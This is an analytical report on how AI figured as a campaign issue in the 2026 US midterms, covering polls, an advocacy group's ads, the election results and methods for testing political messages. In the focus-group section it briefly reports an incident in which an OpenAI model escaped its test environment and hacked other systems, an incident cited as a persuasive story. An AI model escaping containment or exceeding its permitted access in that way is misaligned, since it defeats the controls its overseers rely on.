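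The Times/Siena poll is worse for Flaherty's argument. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, while Democrats led by seven points on the economy and immigration and by eight on the cost of living. But in Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats had a larger lead on AI than on the economy or immigration. Democrats probably had a modest advantage on AI by October, little of which was specific to AI.

Flaherty attributes the change to Trump. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But 61 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents disapproved of his performance as president overall, so AI was not an unusual weakness for him.

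The number of people without a preference may matter more for 2028 than the size of the lead. In Navigator's survey, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation, told them she did not think Democrats would do better. A party could win over many people like her, but more than a year of Trump's opposition to regulation had not led them to prefer Democrats on AI.

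AP-NORC polling has shown that opinion can move faster than this. In early October, Political Wire's *Democrats Gain On Most Important Issues* (2026) quoted the AP's report that Democrats had built a clear advantage on the cost of living and health care "over just a few months". AP-NORC also found Democrats two points ahead on AI.

### How much AI weighed against other issues

Workbench's finding that majorities said AI positions matter to their vote is the group's only published evidence on salience, and it is weak. Hearing the question reminds respondents of AI, and they can say yes without ranking it against other issues. Most people would also say that a candidate's positions on schools, crime, veterans and clean water matter. They may be sincere about all of them, but their answers don't show which issues would decide their vote.

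A larger number from the Rainey Center, a think tank, has the same problem. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reported that 81 percent of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question also combines two subjects, so someone who cares about jobs but has no opinion on AI rules would have good reason to say yes.

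Pollsters get much lower figures for AI when they make people choose among issues. Blue Rose Research, the Democratic data firm where Shor works, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in an early 2026 slide presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. In July, 28 percent of voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent health care, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 16 percent. By early October, the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue had reached a new high in YouGov's polling.

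Questions about the top issue can err in the opposite direction and miss an issue's real influence. A voter who names inflation might still reject a candidate over a data center that she blames for her electric bill. Someone worried that software will take his job will probably answer "the economy". An issue that ranks tenth can also swing a race if the candidates seem alike on the first nine. Blue Rose reported that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Its ranking predates the incidents and warnings of the summer and fall, so AI probably didn't stay at 29th. But nothing in the fall polls suggests that it came near the top. Exit polls are better evidence because they question people who have actually voted.

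### Blue Rose on prices, jobs and catastrophe

Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one problem. In its December 2025 survey, 61 percent said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and 64 percent agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite. In March 2026, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI. Blue Rose concludes that voters care more about who is looking out for them than about whether AI is good or bad. Tomorrow Together's ads end with a similar line about lining pockets.

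The surveys show that both worries are common, but not that voters connect them. Blue Rose asked about prices in a December survey and about AI and jobs in a March survey. Voters may well connect the two, which would help explain why so many campaigns tied data centers to electric bills. To establish this, a pollster would have to show that the same people hold both worries and blame one on the other.

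Other polls also found that voters were concerned about jobs. Working Families Power, a progressive group, helped survey 2,511 working-class registered voters, and 73 percent were concerned that AI would lead to job losses, according to The New Republic. Only 26 percent of Blue Rose's respondents trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI will not cause widespread job losses. Fifty-four percent wanted the government to create good jobs for displaced workers, and 17 percent preferred direct payments.

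The public evidence that voters fear an AI catastrophe is weaker than the claims about it. The published accounts of the spike in fear that Shor described to Politico include no figures. Blue Rose's earlier presentation has one relevant question, in which 69 percent thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people and 17 percent thought it would be mostly beneficial. That shows the fear was already widespread months before the spike, though respondents could have had unemployment in mind as easily as extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so concern about controlling AI had not replaced the older concern about jobs.

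Blue Rose named no outside client in its presentation. The firm works for Democrats, and Shor was publicly urging them to campaign on AI, so the firm had an interest in the result even if nobody else paid for the research.

### How wording can raise a result

Two questions in the Blue Rose survey show how easily wording can change an answer. In March, 52 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, while 56 percent were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure should be smaller, since everyone who fears losing a job to AI should also fear losing a job. Mentioning AI raised the number by bringing a vivid story to mind.

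Small changes in what a poll asks about can also change the results. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. A campaign could cite whichever result better supported its position.

Sponsors can also word a question so that one option sounds more harmful than the other. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, and giving companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58 to 20 percent, but the size of that majority is not very informative because only the other option involved harm to ordinary Americans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center,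 by contrast, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

Polling on preemption is especially sensitive to wording. A pollster could ask whether Congress should block states from protecting children against AI chatbots, or whether the country should have one clear AI standard instead of fifty. Each question describes part of the same policy, and each proposal would probably win a majority. The missing wording of the Workbench surveys therefore matters a great deal. The group also chose which results to release. It had no reason to publish questions on which its message did badly, and readers cannot tell whether there were any.

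Polling on the industry's campaign money calls for similar caution. On October 8, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll that compared AI money with money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. The headline doesn't include the poll's sponsor or the size of the difference, and the quotation beneath it is a warning that candidates seek the industry's support "at their own peril". Ranking AI money as less popular than AIPAC money doesn't show how many people would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over a donation.

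Voters would also have to recognize the donors. In Navigator's survey, 65 percent were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83 percent with Anthropic's Amodei. Musk was well known, and 56 percent of voters viewed him unfavorably and 36 percent favorably, but Republicans viewed him favorably by a margin of 31 points. Whether attacking technology executives carries "zero risk," as Ganapathy claimed, therefore depends on the executive and the voters. An attack on Musk could please Democrats but put off Republicans whose votes a swing-district candidate needs.

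## Whether AI messages won votes in November 2026

All six Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked lost on November 3. Democrats won almost everywhere that day, including dozens of seats where the group spent nothing, so the six losses are weaker evidence that the ads worked than they seem.

### The six results

| Race | Republican | Democrat | Result in 2026 | Last result for the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
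| Arizona 6th | Juan Ciscomani | JoAnna Mendoza | Democrat ahead by about 8 points when the AP called the race | Republican by 2.5 points (2024) |
| Michigan 7th | Tom Barrett | William Lawrence | Democrat won after late-counted votes | Republican by 3.7 (2024) |
| Pennsylvania 8th | Rob Bresnahan | Paige Cognetti | Democrat won | Republican by 1.6 (2024) |
| Wisconsin 3rd | Derrick Van Orden | Rebecca Cooke | Democrat won | Republican by 2.7 (2024) |
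| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted | Sherrod Brown | Democrat by 5.3 | Republican by 6.1 (2022) |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall | Adam Hamilton | Democrat by 5.4 | Republican by 11.4 (2020) |

JoAnna Mendoza had 53 percent of the vote when the AP called the Arizona race two days after the election (Singer, *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani*, 2026). Michigan's 7th district was probably the closest of the four House races, since it came down to late-counted votes (WJR, *From Organizer to Congressman*, 2026).

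Democrats won the national House vote by 14.2 points, after losing it by 2.6 points in 2024. The national swing, meaning the change in the margin between the parties, was 16.8 points. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and at least 45 House seats, some with the help of new district maps.

Forecasters often start from a uniform swing, the assumption that every district moves by the same amount as the country. The four House Republicans had won by less than 4 points in 2024, so with a uniform swing of 16.8 points they would have lost by about 13 to 15. A forecaster using only the 2024 margins and the national swing would have predicted all four defeats, without knowing about Tomorrow Together.

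News reports on the House races mostly emphasized subjects other than AI. Cognetti, the mayor of Scranton, ran against corruption, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Paige Cognetti wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Raw Story's *Dem flips Trump district blue* (2026) credits her attacks on Bresnahan, who had campaigned against stock trading by lawmakers and then made hundreds of trades himself. Cooke campaigned on unions, the Affordable Care Act and Medicare, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Rebecca Cooke wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Mendoza, a retired Marine drill instructor and the daughter of farmworkers, relied heavily on her life story, according to Associated Press' *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

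Michigan was the exception. Green (2026) reported in *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan* that the two candidates had argued over data center construction and the war in Iran. Even there, Lawrence attributed his win to voters' concerns about housing, health care, rising costs and economic security.

These reports describe what the candidates talked about, which may differ from what moved voters. An outside group's ads can also work by reinforcing a story voters already know. Tomorrow Together's line about politicians "lining their pockets" would have suited a campaign against Bresnahan, a congressman who traded stocks, and some viewers in Scranton may have taken it as one more ad about his money. If the ad persuaded them, AI may have had little to do with it.

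### What voters said about data centers

Exit pollsters question voters as they leave polling places and reach early and mail voters by other means. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, and *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) gives the figure as 56 percent. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having a data center built in their community.

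The issue seems to have mattered to far more voters than pre-election polls had found, but the polls asked different questions. In July, Emerson asked voters for their single top concern, and AI and all the other minor issues together drew 16 percent. A voter can have several major factors, so someone who called data centers one might say the same of prices, health care and Trump. CBS noted that data centers were not the most crucial issue. The exit poll does rule out the possibility that voters had barely noticed the subject, which the earlier rankings had left open.

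Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but that doesn't support CBS's conclusion that the opposition helped Democratic candidates. Democrats won 56 percent of the national House vote, so most members of nearly any large group voted for them, including groups defined by something irrelevant to politics. The useful comparison is between opponents of data centers and otherwise similar voters who did not mind them. Even if those groups voted very differently, the cause could run in either direction, since some people who already supported Democrats probably came to dislike data centers after hearing Democratic candidates attack them.

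Republicans' answers are more informative, because a message about AI has to win over voters who agree with the Democrat on the issue but normally vote Republican. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A few in every hundred may have switched, which would be enough to decide a close race, but a single exit poll cannot identify them.

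CBS News (2026) reported that Brown won Ohio voters who opposed data centers in their communities. He also led by wide margins among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Many voters belonged to several of these groups, so the poll does not show whether the data center issue added to Brown's support among people already unhappy with the economy.

Tomorrow Together had emphasized preemption in its House campaign, whereas the exit poll findings CBS published are about data centers. They support the general idea that voters were annoyed with the AI industry, but they don't show that anyone changed a vote over the 2025 moratorium.

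### The Hart Research poll

In a survey that Hart Research conducted after the election for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. According to Climate Power, neither party had an edge on the issue in August. The group released the figures on November 23 in a memo by Lori Lodes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), which summarizes the memo, does not give the sample size.

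A shift of about 21 points in three months would be unusually large for issue trust. Advertising is a plausible cause. The memo cites AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, for a total of $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of that, more than three times the Republicans' $71 million. Voters who saw that imbalance in advertising on a new subject could easily have learned to connect it with Democrats.

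Part of the shift may have come from a change in who answered. A survey of people who voted in 2026 covers an electorate that heavily favored Democrats, while an August survey would also have included people who later did not vote. Some respondents may also have named the winning party because it had just won. And people may have come to trust Democrats more because they had decided to vote for them, rather than the other way around. A man who decided in September to vote for a Democrat because of his grocery bill would probably also prefer Democrats on data centers by November.

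Other results in the memo depend on the wording. Voters agreed by 56 to 20 percent that Trump and the Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people. Few people would defend putting anything ahead of the American people, so the question mostly measures whether respondents accept the accusation. Climate Power also argued in the memo that data centers should run on clean energy, and reported that voters rated solar energy far more favorably than data centers.

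Blue Rose's surveys had not shown that voters connect prices with AI, but Hart's respondents blamed data centers most for rising energy costs, ahead of Trump and the oil and gas industry. Voters may be wrong about how much data centers add to their bills, but a campaign can use the connection because they already believe it.

### Votes on data centers themselves

Mathis reports that multiple communities approved restrictions on data centers in direct votes. Such votes are good evidence of what people want, since people can vote against a data center without abandoning their party or a familiar candidate. However, data center regulation was not on most midterm ballots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

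The places that voted on data centers were also unrepresentative. A town usually holds such a vote because a developer has proposed a data center and enough residents object, so opposition there is probably stronger than in the rest of the country. A ballot measure also tests only agreement with a policy, which was never much in doubt. Tomorrow Together needs to know whether people will choose a candidate because of that policy, and the CBS results suggest that many people voted to keep a data center out of town and for the Republican congressman on the same ballot.

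### Why six wins do not show that the ads worked

Pennsylvania allows a rough comparison between Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked and those it did not. Four of the state's Republican House members lost, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Democrats win 4 GOP-held House districts as Pa. incumbents fall* (2026), and the group had attacked only one of them, Bresnahan. CBS News' *Democrat Bob Harvie unseats Brian Fitzpatrick to represent Pennsylvania's 1st Congressional District* (2026) reported the defeat of another, Brian Fitzpatrick, in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Fitzpatrick had voted for the House version of the budget bill that contained the moratorium, though he opposed the final bill, so Tomorrow Together could have accused him of the same vote as Bresnahan but did not.

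The group also chose districts that Democrats were likely to win in a good year. Carranza (2026), in *Mendoza unseats Ciscomani in Arizona House race*, described the Arizona district as one of the most competitive in the country. CBS News' *Rebecca Cooke defeats GOP Rep. Derrick Van Orden* (2026) described the Wisconsin seat as a top target for Democrats. Choosing close races is sensible for a group that wants to affect who wins, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because close races also attract strong challengers, party money and volunteers, any of which could explain a win.

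Other groups also ran ads about AI. Tomorrow Together's entire $6.5 million equals about 2 percent of the $311 million that AdImpact counted for ads on data centers. In Ohio, Guardrails Alliance also attacked Husted, and data centers were an issue in the campaign. Hendrix (2026), in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, quotes Brown's victory speech: "I do not work for data centers." If the issue won votes in Ohio, most of the credit could belong to Brown, whom voters already knew from his three terms as their senator.

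Comparing each targeted district with the national swing and treating the difference as the effect of the ads would not solve these problems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that competitive districts typically differ from the national swing by about 4 points in either direction, because of scandals, good candidates, local industries and other factors. Suppose also that the ads added exactly 1 point to the Democrat's margin in each of four districts.

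Averaging the four districts cancels some of the local differences but not all. The remaining uncertainty is the typical difference divided by the square root of the number of districts, or 4 ÷ √4 = 2 points. The group would therefore usually find that the average swing in its districts was between 1 point below and 3 points above the national swing. If the ads had done nothing, it would usually be between 2 points below and 2 points above. These ranges overlap so much that the group could not tell from one election whether the ads had worked.

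Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of districts, so reducing it to half a point would take 64 districts (4 ÷ √64 = 0.5). That is more than the number of seats Democrats gained nationwide, and at $1 million a district, the ads would cost $64 million. Even then, the estimate would be reliable only if the group had picked its districts at random. If it had picked districts where Democrats were already gaining, the estimate would be too high no matter how many it used.

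The results are inconsistent on whether AI messages won votes. In the count when the AP called the race, Arizona's 6th district had swung toward Democrats by about 10.5 points, about 6 points less than the nation. A naive reading would be that the ads hurt Mendoza. The Kansas result would suggest the opposite, because Hamilton won by 5.4 points while the Democratic candidate for secretary of state lost by half a point on the same ballot, a difference of about 6 points. In Ohio, Brown's margin was about 2 points better than the combined margin of the state's Democratic House candidates.

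Each of these results has ordinary explanations. Both parties campaign hard in a district like Ciscomani's, while the national swing includes safe seats where the losing side barely competed. Hamilton founded a large Methodist church and ran against a senator with a record to attack. The results are therefore little evidence of whether AI messages won votes, though an advocate for the ads could cite Kansas and a critic could cite Arizona.

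Brown and Hamilton each won by more than 5 points, and the group had entered both races late. To change who won, the ads would have had to shift the margin much more than political advertising usually does. Mendoza's lead in Arizona was larger still. A small effect was most likely to matter in Michigan, where the result depended on late-counted votes, but it is impossible to tell from the count whether the ads had any effect there.

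Even the largest survey of the electorate is too small to show whether AI messages won votes. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the poll questioned about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and its size makes it useful for describing national groups. It found signs, for example, that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024. But spread evenly, 80,000 interviews come to about 184 per congressional district, or fewer than 740 in the four districts the group entered. A candidate's vote share in a sample of 740 has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, several times the effect anyone would be looking for.

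### How much AI helped Democrats

The broader claim that anger at the AI industry helped Democrats nationally does not depend on the group's ads. In TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories, while groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. The AP, in a report carried by PBS News, cited the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three took a hard line on data centers, and the industry has been building many in their states.

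The governors' races suggest that the issue may have won votes, because the candidates themselves made the case in places where voters could see the data centers. But Democrats also won governorships and Senate seats in states less known for data centers. If the issue moved many votes, the states with the most construction should have swung further than the rest. In Ohio, one of the three states PBS News named, the House vote moved toward Democrats by 16.2 points, slightly less than the national 16.8. One state is a crude test, because House totals depend on which seats both parties contest, and the comparison would miss anger that was equally strong everywhere. Still, Ohio's result is some evidence against the idea that living near the construction made voters much more likely to turn on Republicans.

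The losses of the industry's super PACs are even weaker evidence, because the general election candidate they spent the most on was a Republican in a year when Republicans were losing.

Franzen saw "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the result. He noted that the party took Senate seats with very different candidates in seven very different states: Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Hamilton's win was the first for a Democrat in a Kansas Senate race since 1932. Several causes were broad enough to explain a wave across such different states. Concern about inflation had reached a record high in YouGov's measure of top issues, most voters in Quinnipiac's poll disapproved of Trump, and Americans were arguing over a war with Iran. The president's party has also lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War.

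The 2018 midterms, during Trump's first term, allow a rough estimate of how much AI could have mattered. Democrats won the House vote that year by 8.6 points and gained about 40 seats, and AI was not an issue. If Trump's unpopularity helped them about as much in 2026, between 5 and 6 points of their 14-point win came from everything that was new, including the war, higher prices and AI. AI's effect could have been larger if something else in 2026 helped Republicans and offset it, but AI alone probably accounted for no more than a small part of the win.

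Prices and AI partly overlap as explanations, however. A woman who voted against her congressman because her electric bill went up, and who blamed a data center for the increase, was voting on both. The Hart poll suggests there were many voters like her. Without data centers, she might have blamed Trump or the utility and voted the same way. In that case, the issue gave Democrats a vivid way to talk about prices but did not win them an extra vote.

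On this evidence, AI as an issue probably helped Democrats somewhat, mainly through data centers and electric bills, but nobody has shown by how much. The evidence that fears about chatbots, lost state laws or catastrophe moved votes is weaker, because the main published findings from after the election are about data centers.

Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses AI's part in voters' decisions separately from the election's effect on AI policy. The election can have a large effect on policy even if AI had little effect on how people voted, because politicians respond to what they think won, whether or not there is proof that it changed votes. Hendrix collected victory speeches from Iowa to New Hampshire in which Democrats attacked data centers, Musk or Big Tech. On November 11, Josh Hawley of Missouri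 became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centers, according to a Politico report that Mathis quotes.

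## How campaigns test messages, and what $1.1 million can measure

Tomorrow Together has not published its methods, but a program like this can use focus groups, surveys in which people rate messages, randomized online message tests, and field experiments with real ads. Organizations often combine these methods. After the Democrats' defeat in 2024, the progressive group Way to Win assembled ten research projects. Its *Towards Strength* lists polls, focus groups, a study of voter records, an ad test, and a study of whether ads against immigration raids had shifted opinion.

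### Focus groups

In a focus group, a moderator brings together a few people, often of the same sex or political leaning, and asks them to discuss a subject or react to a script. In a dial test, participants also turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like each passage. Researchers learn which words people use, what they misunderstand and which objections they raise without prompting.

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests on AI risk in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details emerged about an incident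 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident and reported "a sizable persuasive effect".

The incident may well have made the danger more believable, but the two scripts also differed in other ways. The second included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. It also replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a few unusually receptive participants.

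Engagious was also measuring worry about catastrophe rather than votes. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the Hugging Face story was not needed to win support for them. It might make people care more about the policies, but a dial test cannot show that.

Focus groups can also disagree with polls, and the disagreement doesn't show which is right. Participants in Way to Win's groups often brought up the war in Gaza, which had not consistently stood out in polls on which issues matter most. Way to Win concluded that the war had come to stand for a wider failure of the system. A few participants may instead have felt strongly about it and others followed their lead. A campaign should treat what it hears in a focus group as ideas to test.

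### Surveys that ask people to rate messages

In a rating survey, hundreds or thousands of people rate how convincing or trustworthy messages are. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed voters unattributed quotations, in random order, from prominent people with strong views on AI. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a net trust rating of -20 for the claim that AI will bring productivity that benefits everyone, meaning distrust exceeded trust by 20 points.

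Pollsters can also make people choose between items in a "maxdiff" exercise. Respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important, and the pollster builds a ranking from many such choices. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used this method in March to rank 40 issues by importance.

None of these ratings measures persuasion. A loyal Democrat may give an attack on technology billionaires the top score, but she would vote for the Democrat anyway. A duller message about electric bills might score lower but change more votes. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds. Ratings are most useful for eliminating claims that voters don't believe, which is cheaper than testing those claims in an experiment.

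### Randomized message tests online

To measure persuasion, researchers need to know how people would have answered without the message. In a randomized message test, a computer randomly assigns some people to see the message and others to see something unrelated, called a placebo, so the groups should otherwise be alike, apart from random error. Both groups answer the same question about their vote, and the persuasion effect is the difference in their support for the Democrat. If 52 percent of those who saw the message support the Democrat and 50 percent of the others do, the effect is 2 points.

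Campaigns can run such tests in days. Blue Rose Research reports in *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) that it tested 21 messages on 5,474 people from May 1 to May 4 and measured how well each moved voters toward a Democratic candidate. Swayable, a competitor, recruits people online and shows them either a video ad or, as a placebo, a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. It then asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to vote for the candidate.

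These tests overestimate an ad's effect on television. Participants have agreed to watch, see the ad without interruption from other ads, and answer the question immediately afterward. A viewer at home may not watch the ad and will not vote until weeks later.

### How many people a test needs

Most persuasion effects are small, so random error can easily hide them. For a test with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

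n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who would support the candidate without the message, and d is the effect the researchers want to detect, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, so a message with no effect will appear to help or hurt the candidate one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80 percent, so it will detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

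If the vote is evenly split, p is 0.5 and 2p(1 − p) is also 0.5. The first part of the formula is about 7.85, so n is about 3.92 ÷ d². Detecting a 2-point effect (d = 0.02) takes about 9,800 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point effect takes about 39,000 in each group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample required.

The cost of a test depends on how many people take part. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses practitioners' estimates of $2.50 per participant and $15,000 to produce an ad. The table applies the $2.50 figure to Tomorrow Together's opening budget and leaves out the cost of production, staff and analysis.

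| Effect to detect | People per group | Cost of one two-group test | Tests that $1.1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | $49,000 | 22 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | $196,000 | 5 |
| 0.8 points | 61,000 | $307,000 | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | $785,000 | 1 |

Tomorrow Together can test more messages with the same money in two ways. Several messages can share one placebo group, so 440,000 interviews, the most that $1.1 million could buy, would cover 43 written messages at the 2-point level instead of 22. Researchers can also ask about party and past votes before showing the message, and subtract the variation that those answers explain. If the answers explain three-quarters of the variation, the test needs only a quarter as many people. But $2.50 per interview is probably too low for a sample limited to swing voters in a few states, and Tomorrow Together also has to pay its staff.

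The bottom row matters most to a group choosing among messages. The group needs to know whether a message about chatbots and children works better than one about electric bills. Learning that an attack on AI companies works better than a video about texting is of limited use, since most political ads probably do. Two decent messages may differ by only half a point, and testing that one comparison without any statistical help would cost most of the budget.

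### What hundreds of ad tests have found

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, a new sample saw either campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance. On average, the ads moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with that many people. They moved candidates' favorability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant.

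Coppock and colleagues looked for circumstances in which ads work well, but found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack and positive ads, and inside and outside the battleground states. The results don't support the assumption, common among campaign consultants, that a small average hides large effects on the right voters at the right time.

Hewitt and colleagues had far more data. Swayable gave them all 146 experiments it had run on candidate ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the analysis covered the whole archive, so the company could not leave out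 disappointing results.

They also found that some ads were better than others. After removing random error, they estimated that the true effects typically differed from the average by 1.5 points in 2018, and by 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2016 study, because a spread of 0.3 points among presidential ads would be almost impossible to detect in a sample of 34,000.

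Nobody could predict which ads would work best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as tone, emotion, new facts and who delivers the message. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and significant result. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favorability in both sets of 2020 races, but not for vote choice. These results give reason to doubt any general rule that Tomorrow Together's research might produce, such as "always attack the executives by name".

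Testing helps a campaign if some ads work better than others and nobody can predict which. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign in which ordinary television advertising wins one vote for every $200. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. With $5 million, it would gain about 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford better tests and shows the winning ad to more people. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing.

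At that share, $1.1 million would be the right amount for a total budget of about $8.5 million to $11 million, somewhat more than Tomorrow Together spent on the midterms. If the group gives its findings to the whole party, which will spend far more than that in 2028, even a small improvement would be worth the money.

The simulation assumes that an ad that does better in a survey will do better on television by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. If the assumption is wrong, a campaign could pay to find the ads that do best in surveys and gain few votes from them.

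### Field experiments

In a field experiment, a campaign delivers its message to randomly chosen voters in a real election and withholds it from others. The campaign usually starts with a voter file, a list of registered voters that records whether each person voted but, because the ballot is secret, not for whom. To learn how people voted, researchers must either survey both groups afterward or randomly assign the message by precinct and compare the official counts. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared precincts to study online ads shown more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

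In the most important review of this research, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017, in print 2018), the political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best guess was that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the earlier studies was one in 175.

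Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing. Only two tested television in the last two months of a campaign, and neither was precise enough to rule out an effect of 1 point. Kalla and Broockman say their best guess for television is also zero, but they have less evidence for it. Their review is therefore strong evidence against large effects from Tomorrow Together's ads, but the ads could still have a small effect that decides a close race.

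They also found exceptions, some of which matter for AI. Campaign contact moved votes in ballot measures by about 3 points on average, probably because voters had no party label to guide them. It also seemed to work in primaries, which Democrats will hold in 2028. In general elections, campaigns could sometimes persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side made an effort to find voters who might switch because of it. In one such experiment, mail moved votes by 3.9 points.

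If opposing AI regulation is as unpopular as Tomorrow Together's founders believe, it might qualify as one of those positions. The campaign would still have to find Republicans and independents who care about it, and polls may not be enough to do that. In 2016, the canvassing organization Working America used early field experiments to identify persuadable voters. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that, in one state, this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They are more cautious in their full article, because the later results came from a weaker design and could be a fluke.

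Field experiments come closest to showing a campaign how an ad affects voting, but they are slow, expensive and rarely large enough to compare two ads. They also need an election. Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi elect governors in 2027, but all three are more conservative than the states likely to decide the presidency. A lift study is a cheaper compromise. An online platform withholds an ad from a random group of users, shows it to others, and later surveys both groups. This tests the ad under ordinary viewing conditions, though it measures opinions rather than votes.

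### Experiments on messages about AI

Few public experiments have tested messages about AI, and most measured concern rather than votes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public, tested messages on 1,063 people. They favor talking about harms to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. With a sample that small, even if they had divided it into only two groups, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 9 points or more on an evenly split question.

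Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. This is evidence against another worry about catastrophe messages, that they distract people from present harms. A campaign can therefore probably run messages about both without one undermining the other, but each ad about catastrophe uses money that could have bought one about jobs.

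Engagious recommends covering both, starting with jobs, data centers and children, then describing a real incident, and finally raising catastrophe. That fits what Trippenbach and colleagues found about nearby harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't contradict it. But a 30-second ad has little room for three steps, and nobody has shown that the sequence wins more votes than its first step alone. Tomorrow Together could find out by randomly assigning people to the full sequence, the first step or a placebo.

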